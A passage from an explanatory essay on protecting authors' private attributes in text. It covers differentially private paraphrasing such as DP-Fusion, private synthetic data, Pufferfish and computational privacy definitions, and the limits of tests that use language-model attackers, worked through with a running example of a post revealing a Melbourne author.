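and chooses the largest λ_i between 0 and 1 that keeps the mixture within a fixed distance of p_pub. It then averages the mixtures for all the groups and samples the next token from the result.

Thareja and colleagues measure distance with the Rényi divergence of order 2. For two distributions P and Q this is

D₂(P‖Q) = ln Σ_v P(v)²/Q(v),

and the limit applies in both directions. Suppose the hook-turn post has one group of secrets, and the model is about to write where the author moved. With the secrets visible, it gives "Brunswick" a probability of 60%. With them hidden, it gives 1%. If the limit is 0.1 and the other tokens keep their relative probabilities, λ comes out at about 0.055, and "Brunswick" gets a probability of 4.2%. With a limit of zero, the model would simply paraphrase the redacted post.

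Two documents count as neighbours if they differ only by the presence of one whole group. If the limit for group i is 2β_i, an output of n tokens from a document with m groups satisfies (ε_i, δ)-differential privacy for that group, with

ε_i = n · ln((m − 1)/m + e^(4β_i)/m) + ln(1/δ).

Thareja and colleagues report average values of ε between 16 and 66 for paraphrases of up to 900 tokens. These values are far below DP-Prompt's budgets but still large. At ε = 16, the differential privacy guarantee alone would not prevent an attacker from picking the right one of five candidates almost every time.

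The formula is also a clumsy guide for small limits. However little the secrets influence the output, it adds ln(1/δ), which is 6.9 at δ = 0.001. Its first term, R, gives a more useful result for short texts. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an attacker who has k equally likely candidates for a secret is right at most

1/k + √((1/k)(1 − 1/k)(e^R − 1))

of the time. With eight groups and the strictest limit in the experiments, 0.01, R is about 0.25 for 100 tokens. An attacker with five candidates can then be right at most 41% of the time, compared with 20% without the paraphrase. This holds for any attack and for any instruction to the model, including one designed to extract the secret. Further paraphrases of the same document add to R. For 900 tokens the expression exceeds 1, so it rules out nothing.

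The measured attacks were much less successful than the bounds allow. The table gives the results of one attack on the court rulings, in which human annotators had marked the secrets. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts the original ruling, so lower is better.

| Method | Perplexity | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the original | 1.03 | 62.7% |
| Paraphrase of the redacted text | 1.46 | 27.7% |
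| DP-Fusion, limit 0.01 | 1.459 | 26.0% |
| DP-Fusion, limit 0.10 | 1.426 | 29.3% |
| DP-Prompt, width 50, temperature 1.75 | 8.44 | 28.7% |

On these documents, DP-Fusion hardly differs from paraphrasing the redacted text. Each of the 100 rulings has three groups of secrets, so the gap between 26.0% and 27.7% is five guesses out of 300. A language model judging which paraphrase kept more information chose DP-Fusion's over the paraphrase of the redacted text 45% of the time at the stricter limit and 56% at the looser one.

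The difference was larger on 181 medical case reports, where marked secrets made up 56% of the text. Paraphrases of the redacted reports had a similarity of only 0.50 to the originals. DP-Fusion with a limit of 10 raised this to 0.83, almost as high as for a paraphrase of the full report, and the attacker succeeded 17% of the time instead of 69%. But the formal bound is meaningless at a limit of 10, because by the formula ε grows by 20 with every token. The 17% success rate is also lower than random guessing would achieve, which suggests that the attack was poorly suited to these texts and that a better one might recover more.

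DP-Fusion combines redaction with a formal bound but, like redaction, protects only marked words. An unmarked word appears in the public version as well as the private ones, so limiting the distance between them does not hide it. When Thareja and colleagues replaced the human annotations with automatic tagging, the attacker's success rate at the strictest limit rose to 38% with one tagger and 45% with another.

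Correct tagging doesn't prevent attribute inference either. DP-Fusion's paraphrase of one ruling described the applicant's lawyer as working in an unspecified jurisdiction, then referred to "the Danish authorities". A paraphrase of the redacted text also mentioned Denmark, so the clue probably came from words the annotators had left unmarked. In the hook-turn post, DP-Fusion would limit what the paraphrase reveals about "Brunswick". But the public version still contains "hook turn", and an attacker could infer Melbourne from that alone.

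DP-Fusion runs the model once on the public version and once for each group, for every token. It also needs the model's full list of probabilities. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk-Aware Privacy Preservation for LLM Inference* that it therefore suits providers and people with open models, rather than users who want to protect a message before sending it to a closed service.

### Synthetic text from many contributors

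Differentially private training, which Xin and colleagues used for their synthetic text, avoids the problem of protecting each text separately. A curator publishes only new documents that the trained model writes, not sanitised copies of anyone's messages.

The standard private training method, DP-SGD, adds randomness during training. Each training document produces a gradient, which is the direction in which it would change the model's parameters. DP-SGD shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, which limits the influence of any one document, and then adds random noise to the sum, as *SynthTextEval* (2025) describes. Because thousands of documents contribute to the training, what they have in common can stand out from the noise, while the details of any single document do not.

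Everything the trained model writes is post-processing, so the curator can publish any number of synthetic documents without using more of the privacy budget. Other methods consult the private documents each time they generate a token instead of training the model on them. *SynBench* (2025) calls this impractical for large collections because the privacy loss grows with every token.

The guarantee compares the release with one the curator would have produced without a single document. Suppose that, without the hook-turn post, there would be a 1 in 1,000 chance that some synthetic post mentions a Priya who moved to Brunswick. At ε = 1, including the post can raise this to at most 2.7 in 1,000, plus δ. The same limit applies to any other sign of the author's city that depends on this one post. The link between hook turns and Melbourne can remain in the release, because many contributors share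 it.

The protected unit is often one document, which may not be enough for a person who wrote several. Someone with 50 posts in a collection protected at ε = 1 per post has a combined ε of 50. If five friends each mention Alice's divorce in separate posts, the budget for that fact is at least 5. The curator can make the person the unit instead, but must then limit the combined influence of all that person's posts. *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (2026) lists repeated participation by the same people among the problems for systems that gather text from many devices.

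Private training needs a large collection of documents and a lot of computation. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) says that it gives the best synthetic text when both are available. Private evolution takes less computation and works with closed models. A public model generates texts, a noisy comparison with the private documents picks out the texts that most resemble them, and the model generates variations on those. Recent evidence suggests that privately training even a moderately large model gives better results than private evolution, according to *ACTG-ARL* (2025).

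How useful the text is depends on the purpose. Xin and colleagues found that it lost almost all its value for medical questions, although they used GPT-2, a small and old model. *DP-SelFT* (2026) reports that models trained on private synthetic text can sometimes perform almost as well as models trained with differential privacy on the real documents. But a classifier may need only a few regularities, such as which words tend to appear in bad reviews, and these can survive in clumsy prose. *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality* (2025) points out that earlier studies had not examined the language itself.

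### Why a small budget removes the message

Synthetic text can be useful at a small ε because its readers want to learn about a population. A single post is harder to keep useful because its readers want to know what the author wrote, and local DP directly limits that. Mattern and colleagues attribute this difficulty to the assumption that any two inputs are neighbours, even a complaint about traffic and a pancake recipe.

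The definition of local DP limits how much of a text's meaning the output can preserve. The probability of an output given the author's text is at most e^ε times its average probability over all texts. The output therefore provides at most ε/ln 2 bits of information about the text. At ε = 1 that is about 1.44 bits, but identifying one of 1,000 equally likely topics takes about 10.

Suppose a sanitised post should let readers identify which of those 1,000 topics it is about. By the formula for k equally likely values, they can be right at most 0.27% of the time at ε = 1 and about 2% at ε = 3. For them to be right 90% of the time, ε must be at least 9.1. That ε would also let an attacker go from 10% to 99.9% confidence in a guess about the author's home city.

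The larger budget permits that inference but does not guarantee it, so the value of ε alone does not show whether an attacker could make it. Suppose a program reads the post, chooses the matching label from a public list of 1,000 topics and applies randomised response to it at ε = 9.1. Readers would get the right topic about 90% of the time. If the label was "traffic", and people complain about traffic equally often in every city, an attacker would learn nothing about where the author lives.

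The mechanisms that produce readable text all relax the privacy guarantee. DP-Prompt needs a privacy budget in the thousands, DP-ST compares a triple only with others of similar meaning, and DP-Fusion does not protect unmarked words. Each choice preserves some of the message, along with whatever it implies about the author.

### Attributes that the message depends on

Some attributes are easy to separate from the message. The author of the hook-turn post can complain about a slow junction on the way to work without mentioning a hook turn, and readers lose only a detail.

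Suppose someone asks whether a medicine is safe to take at their stage of pregnancy. A useful rewrite has to let a pharmacist answer the question, so it has to reveal that the question concerns a pregnancy. Anyone who reads it will probably infer that the author is pregnant.

The same argument applies to any sanitiser. Suppose the part of the meaning that readers need, S, determines the attribute A, so that A = f(S) for some function f. If a reader can recover S from the sanitised text with probability p, an attacker can recover S the same way and apply f, which gives the correct A with probability at least p. A sanitiser that limits every attacker to 60% accuracy on A therefore also limits readers to 60% accuracy on S. Neither a better language model nor a different definition of privacy can remove this conflict between hiding A and conveying S.

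Many cases lie between the complaint and the pregnancy. If an author asks for a dentist near a tram stop in Brunswick and names the suburb, the request reveals their city. They could instead ask how to choose a good dentist, which reveals almost nothing about where they live, but the answer would no longer include an address. For a patient with chest pain, age and sex affect the likely diagnosis without determining it. Rounding the age to the nearest decade might not change the advice, but removing it could make the advice worse.

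## Guarantees for a chosen attribute or a limited attacker

Local DP for whole texts hides the topic of a post as thoroughly as it hides the author's home city, so a small ε removes the message along with the clues about the author. A weaker guarantee might let the author keep more of the text. It could protect only the facts that the author wants to hide, or protect only against attackers with limited computing power, as encryption does.

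### Pufferfish privacy

The framework that Kifer and Machanavajjhala present in *Pufferfish* protects chosen secrets. Whoever uses it must specify three things:

- the secrets, which are statements that may be true or false, such as "this author lives in Melbourne"
- the pairs of secrets that attackers should find hard to tell apart, such as Melbourne and Sydney
- a set of probability distributions that could plausibly have generated the data, each of which also represents the beliefs of one possible attacker.

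For a sanitiser M and an author's text T, Pufferfish privacy requires, for every distribution θ in the set and every output z,

Pr[M(T) = z | Melbourne, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(T) = z | Sydney, θ],

and the same with the cities exchanged. By Bayes' rule, reading the output then changes the odds on Melbourne against Sydney by a factor of at most e^ε, for any attacker whose beliefs are in the set. Post-processing preserves the guarantee, so better reasoning does not help such an attacker.

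Local DP implies the same limit on the odds, but Pufferfish requires only that limit. Its probabilities cover the author's choice of words as well as the sanitiser's random choices, so even a deterministic sanitiser can satisfy it. Suppose a program replaces each post with a topic label such as "traffic" and adds no noise. If each topic is as common in one city's posts as in the other's, the program satisfies Pufferfish privacy for this pair at ε = 0, although it doesn't satisfy local DP at any finite ε.

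Redaction could also satisfy the definition. Suppose, with invented figures, that one redacted sentence makes up 3 in every million posts from Melbourne and 2 in every million from Sydney. Reading it raises the odds that the post came from Melbourne rather than Sydney by a factor of 1.5, which ε = 0.41 would allow. The tool would satisfy the definition at that ε if every other possible output also stayed within the limit.

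A curator can choose pairs that hide a detail but not the broader fact. In an example from Kifer and Machanavajjhala, the curator hides whether Bob has cancer or AIDS but lets people learn that he is ill. An author could likewise hide which Australian city they live in without hiding the country.

### Relying on a model of how people write

Checking the inequality requires knowing how often residents of each city would produce each possible output. Kifer and Machanavajjhala expect an expert in the subject to supply plausible distributions. Nobody can do this reliably for free text, because most texts of any length occur only once and the inequality has to hold for rare outputs too. A language model could estimate the probabilities, but the guarantee would then cover only attackers whose beliefs match its estimates.

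Song, Wang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data*, calculate how much the guarantee weakens when an attacker's beliefs lie outside the chosen set. For each secret, they compare the probability of each text under the attacker's distribution with its probability under a distribution in the set, and find the largest ratio between the two. Let Δ be the natural logarithm of that ratio for the distribution in the set that makes it smallest. The attacker's odds can then change by a factor of up to e^(ε + 2Δ), instead of e^ε.

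Suppose a designer considers only distributions in which "hook turn" is equally common in both cities, and so leaves the phrase in at ε = 0. An attacker knows that it occurs in 1 in 1,000 posts from Melbourne and 1 in 100,000 from Sydney. The closest of the designer's distributions puts it at 1 in 10,000 for both, which is 10 times too low for Melbourne and 10 times too high for Sydney. Δ is therefore ln 10, and the theorem allows the attacker's odds on the author's city to change by a factor of up to 100, which is exactly how much they change when the attacker sees the phrase.

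Small errors compound in longer texts. If the designer and the attacker differ by 5% on the probability of each of 100 independent words, their probabilities for the whole text can differ by a factor of about 130, and the extra factor in the bound is about 17,000. The guarantee is weak unless the designer's model is accurate for whole texts, not just for typical words.

The designer could include more distributions to cover more attackers. But if the set contains every distribution, it includes one in which Melburnians always write the hook-turn post and Sydneysiders always write a pancake recipe. For that distribution, the definition requires

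Pr[M(hook-turn post) = z] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(pancake recipe) = z].

The same argument works for any other two texts, so protecting this one attribute against every possible attacker amounts to local DP for the whole text. Kifer and Machanavajjhala prove the corresponding result for databases and conclude that such protection leaves no utility. This is consistent with Dwork and Naor's proof that no useful database can limit what every attacker learns.

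Song and colleagues show that a smaller set can work well for some data about one person. Their example is a week-long record of someone's physical activity, such as walking or sitting. The secret is what the person was doing at a particular moment, and the release is a noisy count of the time spent on each activity. They assume that each activity depends only on the one before it, so knowing what the person did at 10:30 reveals little about the evening. The noise then has to grow with the time an activity's influence takes to fade, rather than with the length of the record.

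An author's words are also correlated data about one person. But the author's home city can influence the last word of a post as much as the first, so its influence does not fade along the text. A post must also keep its words to be readable, whereas the activity study releases only totals.

### What a second release can reveal

Repeated Pufferfish releases can leak more than the sum of their privacy budgets. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) constructs a procedure that leaks nothing about the secret when run once but can reveal the whole dataset when run twice.

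For an author in Melbourne or Sydney, the procedure would publish the author's own post, unchanged, and a decoy drawn at random from the assumed distribution of posts from the other city. The Melbourne post always comes first. Readers see each possible pair of posts with the same probability wherever the author lives, so ε = 0. If the author runs the procedure again on the same post, the real post appears again with a new decoy, so readers can tell which post is real and infer the city from its position.

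Bai and colleagues call their examples pathological, but point out that nothing in the definition prevents such a collapse. They prove that a mechanism's Pufferfish budgets add up only if it also satisfies inequalities like those of differential privacy. Deterministic redaction cannot satisfy these inequalities, so an author who publishes more than once needs random noise even to protect a single attribute.

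### How correlations weaken differential privacy

Another approach is to start with a differentially private mechanism and calculate how much it limits inference when the data are correlated. Ghosh and Kleinberg (2016) do this for databases in *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*. They call a mechanism ν-inferentially private if its output changes the odds on one person's data by a factor of at most e^ν.

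If people's records are independent, ν equals ε. Suppose a database contains Athena and a twin whose record always matches hers. Changing Athena's value changes both records, so the probability of an output can change by a factor of e^ε for each record, and ν is 2ε. With n identical records, ν is nε. The same applies to the words of a post if they all reveal the same fact.

Most correlations are weaker than this. Ghosh and Kleinberg add up how strongly each record depends on all the others. If the total for every record is at most 1 − c, where c is positive, then ν is at most 2ε/c. For instance, ν is at most 4ε with totals of up to 0.5, and at most 20ε with totals of up to 0.9. A regulator who wanted to guarantee that ν is at most 1 would have to require an ε of 0.25 in the first case and 0.05 in the second.

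Once the totals exceed 1, there may be no limit on how much larger ν is than ε. A slight increase in ε or in the correlations can then sometimes cause an enormous loss of privacy. Even the standard method of adding Laplace noise to the sum of the records gives the worst inferential privacy possible for its ε when the records are positively correlated.

Applying the result to word-level noise would require treating the words and the author's city as entries in a database, and showing that each entry's total dependence on the others stays below 1. Ordinary text is unlikely to meet this condition, because grammar and common phrases can make a word almost certain given its neighbours, and the city is related to every regional expression in the post. The condition is more plausible for a collection of posts by many strangers, provided the attacker already knows the general patterns in how people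 write.

### Protecting one element at a time

In *Element Level Differential Privacy*, Asi, Duchi and Javidbakht (2019) argue that ordinary differential privacy can be stricter than people need, because it hides even the difference between someone who sends hundreds of emails a day and someone who has never typed a word. They aim instead to protect against what they call "reasonable attacks".

Element-level differential privacy divides what a person might do into elements, such as words in a dictionary or websites. Two people count as neighbours if their data differ in only one element, however often they use it. Someone who has texted "Hello!" 50 times is therefore a neighbour of an otherwise identical person who never has. If each message were protected at ε, an attacker's odds between these two people could change by a factor of up to e^(50ε), but element-level protection limits that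 factor to e^ε. A student could use it to hide from his parents whether he has ever sent a swear word.

Unlike Pufferfish, this definition makes no assumptions about how people write, and its privacy budgets add up across releases. But it protects an attribute at ε only if the attribute affects a single element. A home city affects many, including suburbs, football clubs and road rules. If a Melburnian's posts differ from a Sydneysider's in 30 elements, the definition allows the probability of a given output to differ between them by a factor of up to e^(30ε). A designer could group all location clues into one element, but would then have to list them in advance, as a redaction tool does.

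Asi and colleagues use their method to estimate word frequencies and train models on data from many users. To give a single post this protection, a mechanism would still have to randomise any element that might appear in it.

### Attackers with limited computing power

Differential privacy holds against attackers with unlimited computing power, which no real attacker has. Mironov, Pandey and colleagues, in *Computational Differential Privacy*, therefore require protection only against efficient attackers. For every such attacker A, which reads the output and answers 1 or 0, and for all neighbouring inputs x and x′,

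Pr[A(M(x)) = 1] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(M(x′)) = 1] + negl(κ).

Here κ is a security parameter, similar to the length of an encryption key. An efficient attacker's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in κ, and negl(κ) shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in κ.

This version allows software to take its noise from a cryptographic random number generator, whose output no efficient program can distinguish from true randomness. It also helps when two parties hold separate data. For example, if each has a list of bits, their estimate of how many positions differ can be much more accurate than under ordinary differential privacy.

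Redaction fails this definition for the same reason it fails the relaxed one. A simple text search for "hook turn" always distinguishes the redacted post from a pancake recipe, so negl(κ) would have to be at least 1, but it must shrink towards zero.

The definition also gives the attacker an advice string with any content and a length at most polynomial in κ. The advice could be a table of regional phrases and the cities where people use them. Computational differential privacy therefore limits how much an attacker can calculate but not what they know, and inferring Melbourne from "hook turn" depends mostly on knowledge.

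A sanitiser designed for the computational definition would probably not produce more useful text than one designed for ordinary differential privacy. Groce, Katz and Yerukhimovich, in *Limits of Computational Differential Privacy in the Client/Server Setting*, point out that when one party holds all the data, the computational version cannot achieve greater usefulness than the ordinary one if an efficient program can measure that usefulness. If it could, the program would distinguish the computational mechanism from an ordinary private one, which the definition rules out. A program can quickly check whether a sanitised post still reveals its topic, so the usual trade-off between a small ε and a readable message remains.

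*Towards Separating Computational and Statistical Differential Privacy* (2023) reports a task that a single curator can perform under the computational definition but not the statistical one. It also notes that no such difference is possible for many natural statistical tasks.

### Information that a particular attacker can use

Another approach is to measure how much a given class of attackers can learn from a text. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start with a family V of prediction programs. Each program assigns probabilities to the possible answers, and its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right one. Let H_V(A) be the lowest average loss that any program in V can achieve when predicting the attribute A without seeing the redacted text R, and H_V(A | R) the lowest with it. The usable information is

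I_V(R → A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A | R).

Suppose an author is equally likely to live in Melbourne or Sydney. Without the text, the lowest average loss is 1 bit. If no program in V can connect hook turns with Melbourne, the loss stays at 1 bit and the hook-turn post contains no usable information about the city. If V includes a language model that always gives the right city a probability of 95% after reading the same post, the loss falls to at most 0.07 bits, so the usable information is at least 0.93 bits.

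Ordinary mutual information, the special case in which V contains every possible predictor, is hard to estimate for text. But Xu and colleagues prove that one can estimate usable information from a limited number of samples if V is simple enough. A defender could therefore measure how much a fixed class of attackers learns from redacted posts.

The result may not hold for attackers outside that class. Adding programs to V cannot raise the lowest achievable loss, so the usable information cannot fall if the loss without the text stays the same. Xu and colleagues also tested features that earlier methods had trained to hide a sensitive attribute from one class of neural network. On three datasets, these features hid the attribute well from that class but failed to hide it from others.

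### Why redaction is not like encryption

Encryption can keep a message secret from an attacker with limited computing power because reading it without the key requires solving a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for such an attacker. A redacted post has no key, and its intended readers need to understand the words. An attacker can understand them too, and use them to infer where the author lives.

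Current models can do this easily, and the attack that Yan and colleagues use needs only one prompt. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* observes that modern language models can combine weak signals from across a text, so the clues don't have to be obvious.

Encrypted messages can also become readable later, if someone stores them until computers or algorithms improve. But cryptographers can estimate how much computation the best known attack needs and choose a longer key to leave a margin. An editor redacting a text can remove more words and test it again, but cannot calculate how much better a model would need to be to infer the attribute.

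A limit based on today's models may fail when a new one comes out, as the gap between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 showed. The author can then take down the original post, but not copies other people have made.

### When a tested guarantee may be enough

Many texts don't need a guarantee that lasts forever. If someone works out which city a café reviewer lives in, the harm is usually small, so a rewrite that defeats today's attackers may be good enough.

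Hogan, Chator and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about online advertising in *Making Sense of Private Advertising*. They prove that any useful system for targeted advertising reveals information about groups of users, even if its statistics are differentially private. For example, an advertiser can show the same audience two versions of an advert for meal kits, one with a toddler and one without, and learn from the responses whether the audience consists largely of parents. Hogan and colleagues don't treat all such leaks as equally harmful, and they recommend considering how sensitive the information is as well as how much of it a system reveals.

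A tested guarantee holds only if real attackers are no more capable than the ones in the test and have no other relevant information about the author. *IncogniText* (2024), which rewrites a text to suggest a false value such as the wrong age, explicitly assumes that the attacker sees only the one text and has no metadata, such as the author's IP address.

The test must also include attackers who know how the sanitiser works, unless its operator can keep that secret. Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, show that a test without them can mislead. In medical case descriptions, they replaced words that revealed the patient's sex with their opposites, such as "she" for "he". Their score counts only increases in the attacker's confidence in the true sex, so the swapped texts appeared more private than texts with the same words redacted. When they told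 the attacker about the swap, the average probability it gave to the true sex rose from 25% to 77%. A randomly chosen false value would be harder to reverse, because no fixed rule leads back to the truth.

The choice of attacker can also affect comparisons between sanitisers. Duong and colleagues made 504 comparisons between sanitised releases, using different families of language models as attackers. Changing the family altered the verdict in 124 of them. In 119 of those, it changed whether the difference between the releases was statistically clear, and in the other five it changed which release appeared more private. Rankings may therefore be more reliable than claims about how much protection a sanitiser adds.

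Protection that holds on average does not cover everyone equally. If an attacker succeeds on 1% of 10,000 reviews, 100 authors are exposed, probably those with unusual lives or habits. The reviews in the test also have to resemble the ones that people later publish, so a result for café reviews is weak evidence about posts on a forum for people with a rare disease.

Finally, the attribute has to stop being sensitive before attackers improve enough to infer it. Someone hiding which city they are visiting this weekend may need protection for only a few days. A person with HIV may need to hide the diagnosis for decades, and no test on current models can show that a redacted post will keep it hidden that long.
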